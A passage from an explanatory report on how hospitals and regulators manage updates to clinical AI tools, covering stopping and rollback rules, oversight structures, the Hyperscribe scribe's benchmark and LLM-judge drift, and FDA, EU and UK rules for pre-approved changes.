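Under a stopping rule set in advance, the hospital suspends the new version if it produces more than 45 alerts on two consecutive days after the full release, or if an important input goes missing. Such a rule can take effect within days, whereas one based on outcomes may take months. The hospital also has to name someone who can apply the rule at night and at weekends.

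A third signal, the share of alerts that staff dismiss, is harder to interpret because it depends partly on the design of the screen. At NYU Langone, clinicians dismissed some alerts immediately when they did not understand the reasons for them. Dismissals fell after the first screen began to show how the model had weighed its inputs. A lower rate therefore doesn't prove that doctors are making better decisions. A sudden rise after an update would justify a review, though probably not an automatic stop.

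**Rollback.** To return to the old version, a hospital needs the old model, its alert threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. Repairs to the data supply should be stored separately so that a rollback doesn't undo them. Mayo linked the new troponin code to the old input without altering the model, so in principle it could have gone back to an earlier model and kept the repair. A hospital can also check that the old version still works by running it silently for some weeks after the switch, as Michigan did with the sepsis model.

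Restoring the old model removes some alerts that staff are already acting on. In this example, at least 12 patients a day trigger an alert only under the new version. Someone has to review these patients before their alerts disappear, and staff need a second notice explaining why the alerts are being removed.

### Seventy tools and counting

Mayo's routine suited a single model. Inova Health in Virginia had about 70 AI features in use in 2026 and was adding 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. At that pace, it would have more than 200 within a year. At Mayo's rate of 10 to 20 minutes per model per week, checking 70 features would take 12 to 23 hours a week.

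Inova used to keep its inventory in spreadsheets and collect suppliers' answers in Word documents. Suppliers sent performance reports, but each covered a single feature, so Inova struggled to compare them. It has since spent about ten months developing a shared monitoring platform with the company Signal 1. Staff at first chose measures for each tool from scratch, but they now start from standard sets. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says these sets cover about 95% of what a tool usually needs, though this is an estimate from a partner in the product's development. The other 5% may matter most. For example, a standard set could easily have missed the length-of-stay fault in the AEGIS sepsis model.

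Mount Sinai in New York uses more than 100 AI applications and built about a third of them itself. Its AI assurance laboratory, a dedicated team, tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before release, monitors them afterwards, and sends recommendations to the health system's AI governance group. Testing takes a lot of staff time, so Mount Sinai is trying the Signal 1 platform on four very different tools to see whether it can match the laboratory's work with less effort. The laboratory could also compare old and new versions of a tool after a supplier's update, but TechTarget describes only testing before first use and monitoring afterwards.

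The laboratory does for AI roughly what a hospital's quality unit does for the rest of its care. Quality units count infections and falls, investigate incidents and check whether changes in practice have helped. A quality unit for AI would keep a list of the versions in use, monitor their alerts and follow up on complaints from the wards. Small hospitals could add these tasks to their existing unit, but someone there would need to understand both statistics and the clinical work.

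### What the Joint Commission asks for

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, also favours using existing units. Its 2025 guidance with CHAI, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, advises hospitals to monitor AI through their quality, patient safety and compliance structures where possible, and to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones.

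Under the guidance, hospitals should set up a channel for suppliers to tell them about changes to a model, since a change "might require an unplanned performance check". They should also treat a serious drop in performance after an update as a patient safety event and record it in their incident system. Where appropriate, they should share the details, without names, through an outside body such as a patient safety organisation, so that other hospitals with the same model can learn of the problem.

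These duties are useful, but the hospital must still decide how to carry them out. The guidance sets no deadline for a supplier's notice, so a supplier could notify the hospital after the update and still comply with the wording. It doesn't specify which changes need a check, what the check should include, who may refuse the new version or how to roll it back.

In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that it covers hospitals and health systems, not individual AI products. Ken Grubbs, who oversees the commission's certification operations, told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need some kind of registry of the products they use and have to track changes to it. This is a firmer expectation for managing updates than advice to keep in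 touch with suppliers.

The commission left the details to each hospital. Its chief digital officer, William Walders, said it had considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee but decided against it because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler. This flexibility lets small hospitals take part, but it also means two certified hospitals could treat the same update very differently, with one running a silent trial and the other only recording the new version in its registry.

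CHAI's governance playbooks, released in May 2026, cover more of the necessary controls, including clinician override, criteria for retiring a tool, and contracts with audit rights and exit clauses. They also list version control and change management, but under "AI policy," so the terms may refer to the hospital's policy documents rather than its models.

### Whether a clinician's signature is control

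*Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, an online guide, recommends that clinical leaders, along with legal and security staff, approve the riskiest AI proposals before they advance. This approval comes at the start of a project, so having clinicians approve every later update as well would take more of their time.

Suppose a hospital has 70 tools, each receives two updates a year, and a doctor needs two hours to review an update properly. Reviewing the updates would take 280 hours a year. Reviewing 12 new tools a month at the same pace would add 288 hours, for a total of about 11 hours a week. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each review could finish in less than an hour a week, but could do little more than read the supplier's summary and sign.

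Even with more time, expertise would remain a problem. Faust explains that finding a fault in a model takes both statistical and clinical judgement, and sometimes weeks of data. No doctor could have spotted the missing troponin code by looking at a handful of patients, because it is normal for a patient not to have a troponin result. An IT department that didn't know how often doctors order the test would also struggle to recognize the fault.

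The doctor also depends on what the supplier discloses. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that hospitals struggle to verify suppliers' data practices and the integrity of their models. A contract can require more openness, but CHAI acknowledges that community health centres have little bargaining power. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and withdraws the old version, refusing the update means giving up the tool.

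Sign-off can still be useful. It makes a named person responsible and gives the hospital a reason to produce a comparison it might otherwise skip. Some questions are also for clinicians to decide, such as whether finding three more patients is worth two more hours of work. Sign-off gives the doctor control if they have seen results from the hospital's own patients and can keep the old version running by refusing the update. Otherwise, it may do harm, because the doctor takes responsibility for a choice the supplier has already made.

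### Central committees or departments

A central committee can pay for skills that no single department could afford, and it can spot problems that cross departments. The Epic upgrade that caused errors in Control Tower could have affected any other model that used the same records. If each department watched only its own tools, several teams might investigate the same fault separately. Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, manages all its AI through three central groups for consistency.

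Another argument for central review is independence. Under Inova's old process, the leader who sponsored a tool also completed its ethics assessment. A department head who has argued for a tool's funding may be slow to admit that the latest version is worse.

Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, told Becker's Hospital Review that a single committee responsible for everything can become a "choke point", and that clinical specialties know best what they need. Emory encourages departments to set up their own oversight and refer riskier cases for central review. The triggers he listed for referral include conflicts of interest and tools that deal with patients autonomously. They don't include a new version of an existing tool, so an update could bypass central review unless the department chose to refer it.

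A delay in suspending a faulty tool can do more harm than a delay in approving a useful update, because the faulty tool may mislead staff every day it runs, while a late update only postpones an improvement for patients. This suggests letting departments suspend a tool at once, while a central group with statistical staff approves new versions and decides when a suspended tool can return. Departments would sometimes suspend a tool that was working well, but the central group could correct that mistake within days.

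The IHI recommends a similar balance of central coordination and local accountability. This arrangement needs an explicit rule about who makes the final decision on a tool, because in practice it may be top executives or the individual managers who buy the tool (Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, 2024).

Control Tower would fit this arrangement easily, since the palliative care team could stop using it without affecting anyone else. A sepsis model serves the emergency department and many wards, so one department should not be able to switch it off for all of them. A department could instead silence the alerts for its own patients while the model kept scoring them, so that the central group would have recent scores to examine when deciding whether to turn the alerts back on.

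## Hyperscribe: updating a language-model tool inside the health record

Mayo built Control Tower itself, so it could keep an old version as long as it liked. Hospitals have less freedom with tools built on another company's language model, because that company can withdraw the model. Hyperscribe is one such tool. Canvas Medical, a San Francisco company that sells electronic health records, built it to listen to a patient's visit and draft the chart entries for the clinician.

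### From a conversation to a chart entry

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe how Hyperscribe works. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has stopped taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, because it made her cough. The tool handles this in four stages:

1. A speech-recognition service turns the recording into text and labels each speaker.
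2. A language model lists everything in the text that belongs in the chart, including the medication change.
3. The tool fills in a form for each item and matches the wording to standard codes, such as the code for lisinopril.
4. Using the patient's full chart, it turns each form into a structured entry, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a plan.

Hyperscribe repeats these stages for each stretch of audio, typically in about eight seconds, and later rounds can correct earlier entries. The separate stages make faults easier to trace. For example, if lisinopril appears in the transcript but not in the list from stage 2, the model missed the change at that stage.

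### Why notes can change when nobody retrains anything

Neither the hospital nor Canvas trains the base model, the general-purpose language model that does the reading and writing. Canvas steers it with prompts, which are written instructions sent along with the transcript. The resulting note depends on the model and on everything it receives, so a change to any of these parts can alter it:

| Part | Example of a change |
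|---|---|
| Base model | Canvas tested newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Prompts | Canvas told the model to distinguish the patient from the clinician and relatives |
| Tools | Canvas switched to another speech-recognition service |
| Record templates | A practice asks for a template for one specialty |

A log of base models would not record the other three kinds of update. Language models can write different notes from the same recording, so one strange note does not prove that anything has changed, and a hospital has to compare many notes.

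Clinicians can change some of the prompts themselves to control, for example, the level of detail, and Canvas Medical's *Hyperscribe* help pages explain how. But a practice's own prompts may work well with one base model and badly with the next, and Canvas's tests of its standard versions might not show this.

### Seven versions tested on 823 cases

Canvas's policy is to test every change on a fixed set of cases before release. The set has 823 cases, of which 736 come from real visits by 168 patients and 87 are synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring rubrics for them. A rubric lists what a good note of that particular visit should contain and gives each item a weight. A language model then reads the note and scores each item from 0 to 1. The note's score is the weighted average:

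**score = 100 × sum of (weight × item score) / sum of weights**

For example, a note scores 65% if it fully meets an item weighted 5, half meets one weighted 3 and misses one weighted 2.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team validated the rubrics. Each clinician compared three to five notes of the same visit, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. The model scored both notes against the rubric three times. Canvas accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. About half of the 5,797 rubrics passed, and the team used 1,646 of those, two per case.

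This test confirms that a rubric can separate a good note from a bad one. The typical gap between the two was 83 percentage points, though, and successive versions of a tool usually differ by far less.

For each version, the team generated ten notes per case, half with OpenAI's models and half with Anthropic's.

| Version | Main change | Median score | Lowest quarter of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
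| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | up to 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | up to 50.7% |
| 3 | Format of the structured data | 83.6% | up to 50.0% |
| 4 | Search for items by note section | 83.3% | up to 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer base models | 94.7% | up to 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simple stages | 94.8% | up to 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | up to 80.0% |

The median rose only when Canvas replaced the base models. Its own engineering in versions 2 to 4 left the median almost unchanged, although version 4 improved the weakest notes. The base models, the part of the tool that Canvas controls least, therefore seem to matter most, and a forced replacement could also make the notes worse.

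Canvas paid for the evaluation, and its own staff and contractors ran it. Five of the clinicians who helped validate the rubrics are also authors. The clinicians chose the best and worst notes without knowing which company's model had written each one, which removes one source of bias, but no outside group has repeated the comparison. The study measured how faithfully notes recorded the visit and did not test whether patients received better care.

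Using the same cases for all seven versions makes the scores comparable. It also lets developers gradually tune the tool to those cases, which is the selection bias that BRIDGE is meant to prevent. Shah and colleagues do not report a non-inferiority margin, so it is unclear how large a fall in the score would have blocked a release.

The benchmark may also be getting too easy. At least a quarter of the scores for versions 5 to 7 were 100%, which leaves little room to show further improvement. These perfect scores also make rankings less reliable. When two clinicians' rubrics were used to rank the same ten notes, the median agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, fell from 0.47–0.57 for the first four versions to 0.38–0.43 for the last three. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, and a tau of 0.4 means that the two rubrics put about 70%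 of pairs of notes in the same order.

### Feedback, technical monitoring and cost

Some problems appear only once a tool is in use. Between September and December 2025, Canvas collected 107 comments from clinicians using Hyperscribe with patients. In one, a clinician reported that the tool had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Canvas traced the fault to a vague prompt, rewrote the prompt and changed the speech-recognition service, and complaints of this kind became rare.

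Over the three months, error reports fell from 79% to 30% of comments, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. This fits Canvas's claim that the fixes worked, but the comments came from early adopters, and clinicians who had given up on the tool would not have sent any. Feedback also covers only the mistakes clinicians notice, and a missing sentence is easier to overlook than a wrong one.

Technical monitoring tracks speed and failures at each stage. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note hit at least one error, often because the model returned data in the wrong format. Automatic retries fixed most of these, so 99.6% of attempts succeeded, though a note that arrives quickly and in the right format can still be wrong. When audit logging is on, the system also stores the prompts, the responses and the model's configuration, so staff can identify which version produced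 a disputed entry.

Canvas tracks costs because they limit how often it can test. The clinicians spent 919 hours over five months, mostly on the rubrics. After that, running a new version through the full benchmark cost about $3,600. Canvas developed version 6 to save money, and it cut the cost of running the models by an estimated 20% to 30% with no fall in the median score.

### Pinning a version until the supplier withdraws it

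Developers can pin a base model by requesting a specific dated version instead of the one the supplier currently recommends. This prevents an unannounced switch to a newer model, but the prompts, templates and speech recognition can still change. Pinning works only while the supplier keeps the old model available.

Shah and colleagues ran Hyperscribe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic now promises at least 60 days' notice, down from a general minimum of six months in an earlier copy of the page.

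OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. This gave customers three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. Both models named in the Hyperscribe study therefore had a retirement date within a year of its publication. Some cloud companies that resell these models set their own dates, which may give customers more time.

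Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, does not extend retirement dates. On its standard service, customers can choose an automatic upgrade or let the tool stop working on the retirement date. In March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and automatically moved customers on one type of service to GPT-5.1. Because Microsoft had not previously offered GPT-5.1 on that service, those customers could have tested it beforehand only on another type.

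A hospital may also hear about a model's retirement late, because Anthropic emails the notice to its own customer, Canvas, which then has to pass it on. The hospital's contract with Canvas should specify how quickly. Sixty days may be enough to rerun an existing benchmark and fix any problems that turn up, but not to write the rubrics from scratch or run the new version silently for months, as NYU Langone does with new tools.

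After the retirement date, the hospital can still restore an old prompt but not the old base model. The old settings may not carry over either, because some newer Claude models don't allow changes to "temperature", which controls how much the wording varies. A hospital that hosts its own models, like the Belgian one described earlier, can choose when to retire them, but it has to pay for the computers and staff needed to run them.

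### The judge can change too

Suppliers also retire the models that developers use for testing. Canvas had used OpenAI's o3 to write additional rubrics, and OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown on 11 December 2026. If the model that scores the notes is also replaced, the scores may change even though the notes are the same.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI judge" for a model that grades another system's output. A judge changes when its supplier updates the underlying model, even under the same product name, or when someone revises its prompt or rubric. The paper cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which changing only the judge's prompt raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%.

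A newer judge model is not always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges on four sets of non-clinical texts. In one family of models, moving from the smallest to the next size raised accuracy on one test from 46% to 62%. In the other family, no new release was significantly more accurate than the one before, and the latest still changed 15% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

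A hospital can detect a change in the judge by having it score the same notes again. Suppose clinicians have reviewed 200 notes and found serious errors in 40. The old judge flagged 30 of these 40 notes, and the updated judge flags only 20. The notes and labels are the same, so the judge must have changed. Without this check, the drop in correctly flagged notes from 15% to 10% of the total would look like an improvement in the scribe.

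*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the same logic in an experiment. Successive versions of a judge receive identical texts and information, so any difference in scores comes from the judge.

Fixed notes cannot show how well the judge handles new kinds of notes. The 200 notes came from an earlier version of the scribe and from the patients the clinic had then. A new base model may make different mistakes, and the judge may miss them while still flagging 30 of the 40 old ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to review fresh notes too, including a random sample of those the judge passed. If clinicians disagree with the judge more often on fresh notes but its results on the fixed ones stay the same, the scribe or the patients have probably changed.

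Fresh cases matter even more when developers use the judge's scores to choose between versions, because the winning version may be the one whose mistakes the judge overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version directly with the old one on sealed cases that played no part in development. The assessors should not know which version wrote each note or how the judge scored it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how feasible or useful these proposals are.

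### Better notes that omit medication changes

Suppose Canvas has to replace a base model and tests the new version on 800 visits. In 200 of them, the doctor or patient mentions a medication change, and recording it counts for 10% of the note's score. The old version records 190 of the 200 changes and averages 90% on everything else. The new version records only 170 but averages 95% on everything else, because its notes are clearer and better organised.

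| Check | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all 800 visits | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Average score, the 200 visits with a change | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| Medication changes missing | 10 | 30 |

The new version omits three times as many changes, yet its average score is higher, even among the 200 visits where the omissions occur. It would therefore pass a release rule based on the average. Technical monitoring would also miss the omissions, because it does not count an entry as failed if the model never tried to create it.

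Scoring the medication item separately would reveal the problem, but only if the judge detects the omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes, one intact and one with a planted error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (50% is chance).

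Fox, who works for an AI evaluation company, and his colleagues got better results by first listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one. Their most cautious method flagged 25% of the notes that had an omission and 3% of those that didn't. In the example, it would flag about 8 of the old version's 200 notes and 12 of the new version's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

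A simple program can check medication entries more reliably than a judge can. Hyperscribe produces structured entries, so clinicians can write down the correct medication entry for each of the 200 visits once, and the program can compare every new version's entries with that list. This is a regression test, a fixed set of cases used to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. It serves much the same purpose as the compatibility measures for risk scores. The program would report 30 missing changes instead of 10, and could list the visits for a clinician to read. Ordinary rubrics may not already cover medication changes, because Canvas's clinicians found them among the hardest things to write into a rubric.

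Clinicians comparing the two versions blind would also find the problem if they reviewed enough visits with a medication change. In a random sample of 50 visits, only about 12 would include a change, and the new version would omit about two of them. If all 50 visits included one, the new version would omit seven or eight, compared with two or three for the old version. Audits after a staged release also need enough of these visits. Staff should select them from the transcripts, because a note that omits a medication change looks like a note of a visit without one.

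The hospital and Canvas should agree on a limit before the test, for example no more than 15 missing changes out of 200. If the new version exceeds the limit, they can use the logs to find the stage where the changes disappear, and Canvas may be able to fix the prompt for that stage. Canvas should then rerun the whole benchmark, because later stages depend on the corrected output and the new prompt could cause other omissions.

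Clinicians can refuse the new version and keep the old one until the supplier's retirement date. After that, they would have to accept another base model, stop using the tool, or, if Canvas allows it, switch off the tool's medication entries and record medication changes themselves.

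## Changes approved in advance: the rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

A manufacturer that wants to update an AI tool may need a regulator's permission as well as the hospital's. If the tool counts as a medical device, a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application, even if it only restores accuracy the model has lost. The manufacturer can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its first application. The plan describes the future changes and how the manufacturer will test them, and the regulator authorises it together with the device.

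The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed predetermined change control plans for AI in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, came out on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It keeps the three-part plan from the 2024 edition. The FDA Group, which publishes a newsletter on the agency, reports that the revision removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy.

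### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and each change specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a model on more data of the same kind, accept images from new makes or versions of scanner, or adapt the model to a particular group of patients. A maker of breast-screening AI could, for example, plan for X-ray software upgrades like the one that tripled recalls in Grampian. The device must keep its original intended use.

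The description should also cover how often changes will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Local versions are possible if the manufacturer explains what would justify them. The manufacturer could therefore retrain a model separately for each hospital under a single plan.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change, from collecting new data to releasing the new version. The manufacturer uses different patients' data for training and testing, specifies what will trigger retraining, and sets the results a new version must achieve. It compares each new version with both the original and the one before it, which helps prevent small permitted losses in performance from adding up. Software such as AEGIS could run much of this process.

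If a version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release that version. The manufacturer can repeat the tests if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when somebody loaded the wrong data file, for example, but a manufacturer that repeats the tests often enough will eventually pass by luck.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, retraining a model and adding support for a new scanner might each lower its scores slightly. Either change might be harmless alone, but together they could push many cancers below the alert threshold.

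The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales.

### A plan for an intensive-care alarm

The FDA illustrates its guidance with an invented device that reads heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original catches 90% of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points, so a new version must catch at least 88%. Two retrained versions both raise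 clearly fewer false alarms:

| | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 89.5% | 88.4–90.6% | Release |
| Version B | 89.5% | 87.0–92.0% | Do not release |

Versions A and B look equally good, but version B's real sensitivity could be as low as 87%. After releasing version A, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and keeps the results in its own records, but doesn't have to apply to the FDA again.

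In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. Even though the change is an improvement, the manufacturer needs a new application because the plan included no method for testing such predictions.

This margin applies only to the comparison with the original device, so the plan should also limit the loss from one version to the next.

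The FDA recommends that a device's public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests, the results a new version must achieve and how users will hear about updates. The manufacturer can leave out trade secrets, so a hospital may learn that a margin exists but not how large it is.

### What hospitals learn about an update

The FDA wants the labelling of such a device to warn users that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data that support it and the device's current performance.

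An appendix lists questions for manufacturers to consider, and several of them concern the problems clinicians face after an update:

- How will a user who looks at an output see which version produced it?
- Can users read the new labelling before the update, or opt out of it?
- Is there a plan for returning to an earlier version?
- Will the manufacturer run earlier patients through the new model and report any differences that matter for their care?

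The last question comes close to a compatibility test, but the questions are not requirements. The FDA says some will not apply to every device, so a manufacturer could decide against an opt-out and still receive authorisation.

### Software outside device review

Some hospital software needs no FDA authorisation, so its supplier needs no change plan. In 2016, Congress excluded certain software from the legal definition of a device, including much administrative software. Congress also excluded software that advises clinicians, provided it does not analyse medical images or signals and clinicians can check the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on it.

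Breast-screening AI is a device under this test because it analyses images, while a program that reminds a doctor of a published guideline usually isn't. Sepsis models are harder to classify, since a doctor can see a patient's test results but often not how the model weighted them. Epic released its sepsis model without FDA authorisation, so hospitals and outside researchers had to find out how well each version worked.

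The rules are also unclear for models that hospitals train themselves. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2026) describes a petition from Mosaic Clinical Technologies about models that interpret both images and text. The company asks whether such a model is already a device if its supplier expects hospitals to train it further on their own data, and whether it would be a finished device or only a component. If the FDA called it a component, the hospital that completed it might look more like the manufacturer.

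A plan has to describe specific changes, which is difficult for tools built on another company's language model. Canvas, for example, cannot know what OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model will be like. It could commit in advance to a set of tests, but it could not describe the new model.

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering a range of controls for updates, including those made by the developer of the underlying model. These would range from only requiring the manufacturer to document the change in its own quality system to requiring authorisation before release, with PCCPs as one possibility in between.

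According to The FDA Group, the paper also proposes a new type of master file for the underlying models and a role for users in planning how to monitor a device after its release. An FDA official described the paper as a starting point rather than policy, so its proposals do not yet protect hospitals.

### Six devices that reported retraining

Before these plans became common, manufacturers rarely told the FDA that they had retrained a model. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 567 FDA authorisations covering 416 AI devices, using data up to July 2023. The study counted a later authorisation as an update if the same manufacturer had obtained it for a device in the same product category and had named the earlier device as the basis for comparison.

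Manufacturers had updated 101 of the 416 devices at least once. Some devices had several kinds of change:

| Reported change | Devices |
|---|---|
| New or additional prediction task | 55 |
| Change unrelated to the model, such as a new display | 37 |
| Unspecified change to the model | 22 |
| New type of input | 21 |
| New model design | 13 |
| Retraining on new data | 6 |
| New group of patients | 5 |

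The six retrained devices are 1.4% of the total, and only three of the six reports gave any indication of how much data the manufacturer had used. The true number of retrained devices is probably higher, because some of the 22 unspecified changes may have involved retraining and the study could not include updates too small to need a new authorisation.

Wu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers earn more from new features than from maintaining an old model, and that new data, computing and regulatory applications are all expensive. The figures support the point about incentives, because manufacturers went through the application process for 95 other devices, mostly to add something they could sell. The burden of applying therefore cannot be the only reason they so rarely retrained. PCCPs make retraining cheaper but do not give manufacturers a way to profit from it.

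The data end before the FDA finalised its guidance on PCCPs, so the study can't show whether the plans have led to more retraining.

### Retraining for one hospital and losing another

Wu and colleagues also tested how retraining affects a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. They trained a model at each of three US hospitals and tested it at the other two. They then trained each model further on 5,000 images from the new hospital and tested it at both the original hospital and the new one.

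| First trained at | Then retrained at | AUROC at the new hospital | AUROC at the first hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

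Retraining always improved the model's performance at the new hospital, by an average of about 0.075, but always reduced it at the first hospital, by an average of 0.176. The loss was larger than the gain in five of the six cases. A supplier that retrained its model on one customer's images and sent the result to everyone could therefore make it much worse elsewhere, while tests at that customer alone would show only the improvement.

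The result is weaker evidence against authorising one model for every hospital than Wu and colleagues suggest, because they used only new images in the second round of training, which is when a model is most likely to forget what it learned before. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, describe a common remedy, which is to mix some of the old images with the new ones, but the experiment did not test it. Local versions would also avoid the problem, since the first hospital could keep its own model, but the supplier would have to maintain and monitor many versions.

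### Planned changes under EU law

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include regulators from the United States, the EU and the UK, published guidance on plans for changes approved in advance in August 2026 (IMDRF (2026)). The guidance uses the same three parts as the FDA's plan and limits planned changes to the original intended use. Under the guidance, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, regulators should also match their scrutiny to the risk and base decisions on evidence gathered throughout a product's life. Each country still has to put the guidance into its own law.

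In the EU, AI medical devices fall under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation covers all medical devices and requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess all but the lowest-risk ones before they go on sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which normally include any AI device that needs a notified body's assessment. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU guidance treats the two laws as applying together and encourages manufacturers to comply with both through one process.

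Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider (the company responsible for the system) did not plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after their release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider set out in the documents for the first assessment.

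González and colleagues see this as much the same arrangement as a PCCP, while Lee and colleagues describe the European route for pre-authorised changes as limited. Lee and colleagues' more cautious view seems right for now, because Article 43(4) settles only whether the AI Act requires a new assessment, and the notified body may still have to approve the same change under device law. González and colleagues also note that neither the US nor the EU rules define an improvement. If a new version is better for some patients and worse for others, the manufacturer has to decide in advance what to do.

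The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Under a European Commission proposal from December 2025, most of these duties would apply to medical devices only through device law if lawmakers agreed.

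In the meantime, the Medical Device Regulation applies, which requires manufacturers to collect and evaluate experience with devices in use and to respond to incidents. If a hospital's AI gets worse after an update, the main legal route to a repair is therefore to report the problem to the manufacturer.

### When a hospital takes on a manufacturer's duties

Under the AI Act, a hospital that uses an AI system is a deployer. Once the high-risk duties apply, it will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it will also have to suspend use and tell the provider.

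The provider must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, disregard an output and stop it. These rules support clinicians' power to overrule and suspend a tool, but do not give them a vote on the next version.

A hospital can become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes its intended purpose. Similarly, under device law, anyone who alters a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital remains an ordinary user if it chooses an alert threshold within the range in the instructions, but it may lose that status if it retrains the model on its own initiative. Applying an adult sepsis model to children probably changes the model's intended purpose.

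Local training is not always a modification of this kind. Epic recommends that hospitals train version 2 of its sepsis model on their own patients' data. If a European manufacturer included such training in its original assessment and instructions, a hospital that followed the instructions would be using the device as intended. If the hospital went further, for example by adding inputs, it could become responsible for the result.

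EU device law has lighter rules for devices that a hospital makes for its own patients, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. A hospital that retrained a commercial model would have to argue that the original did not work well enough for its patients. It would also face more legal risk if a patient came to harm, because the revised Product Liability Directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as a manufacturer. Lee and colleagues explain that the directive lets courts presume a product was defective when its manufacturer cannot show adequate documentation or monitoring.

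These rules may discourage the hospitals best able to repair a model. The Toronto team rescaled its own troponin values and rewrote its software. A European hospital that bought its model might find it legally safer to report the fault and wait, even if its data scientists knew how to fix it.

### The UK's AI Airlock

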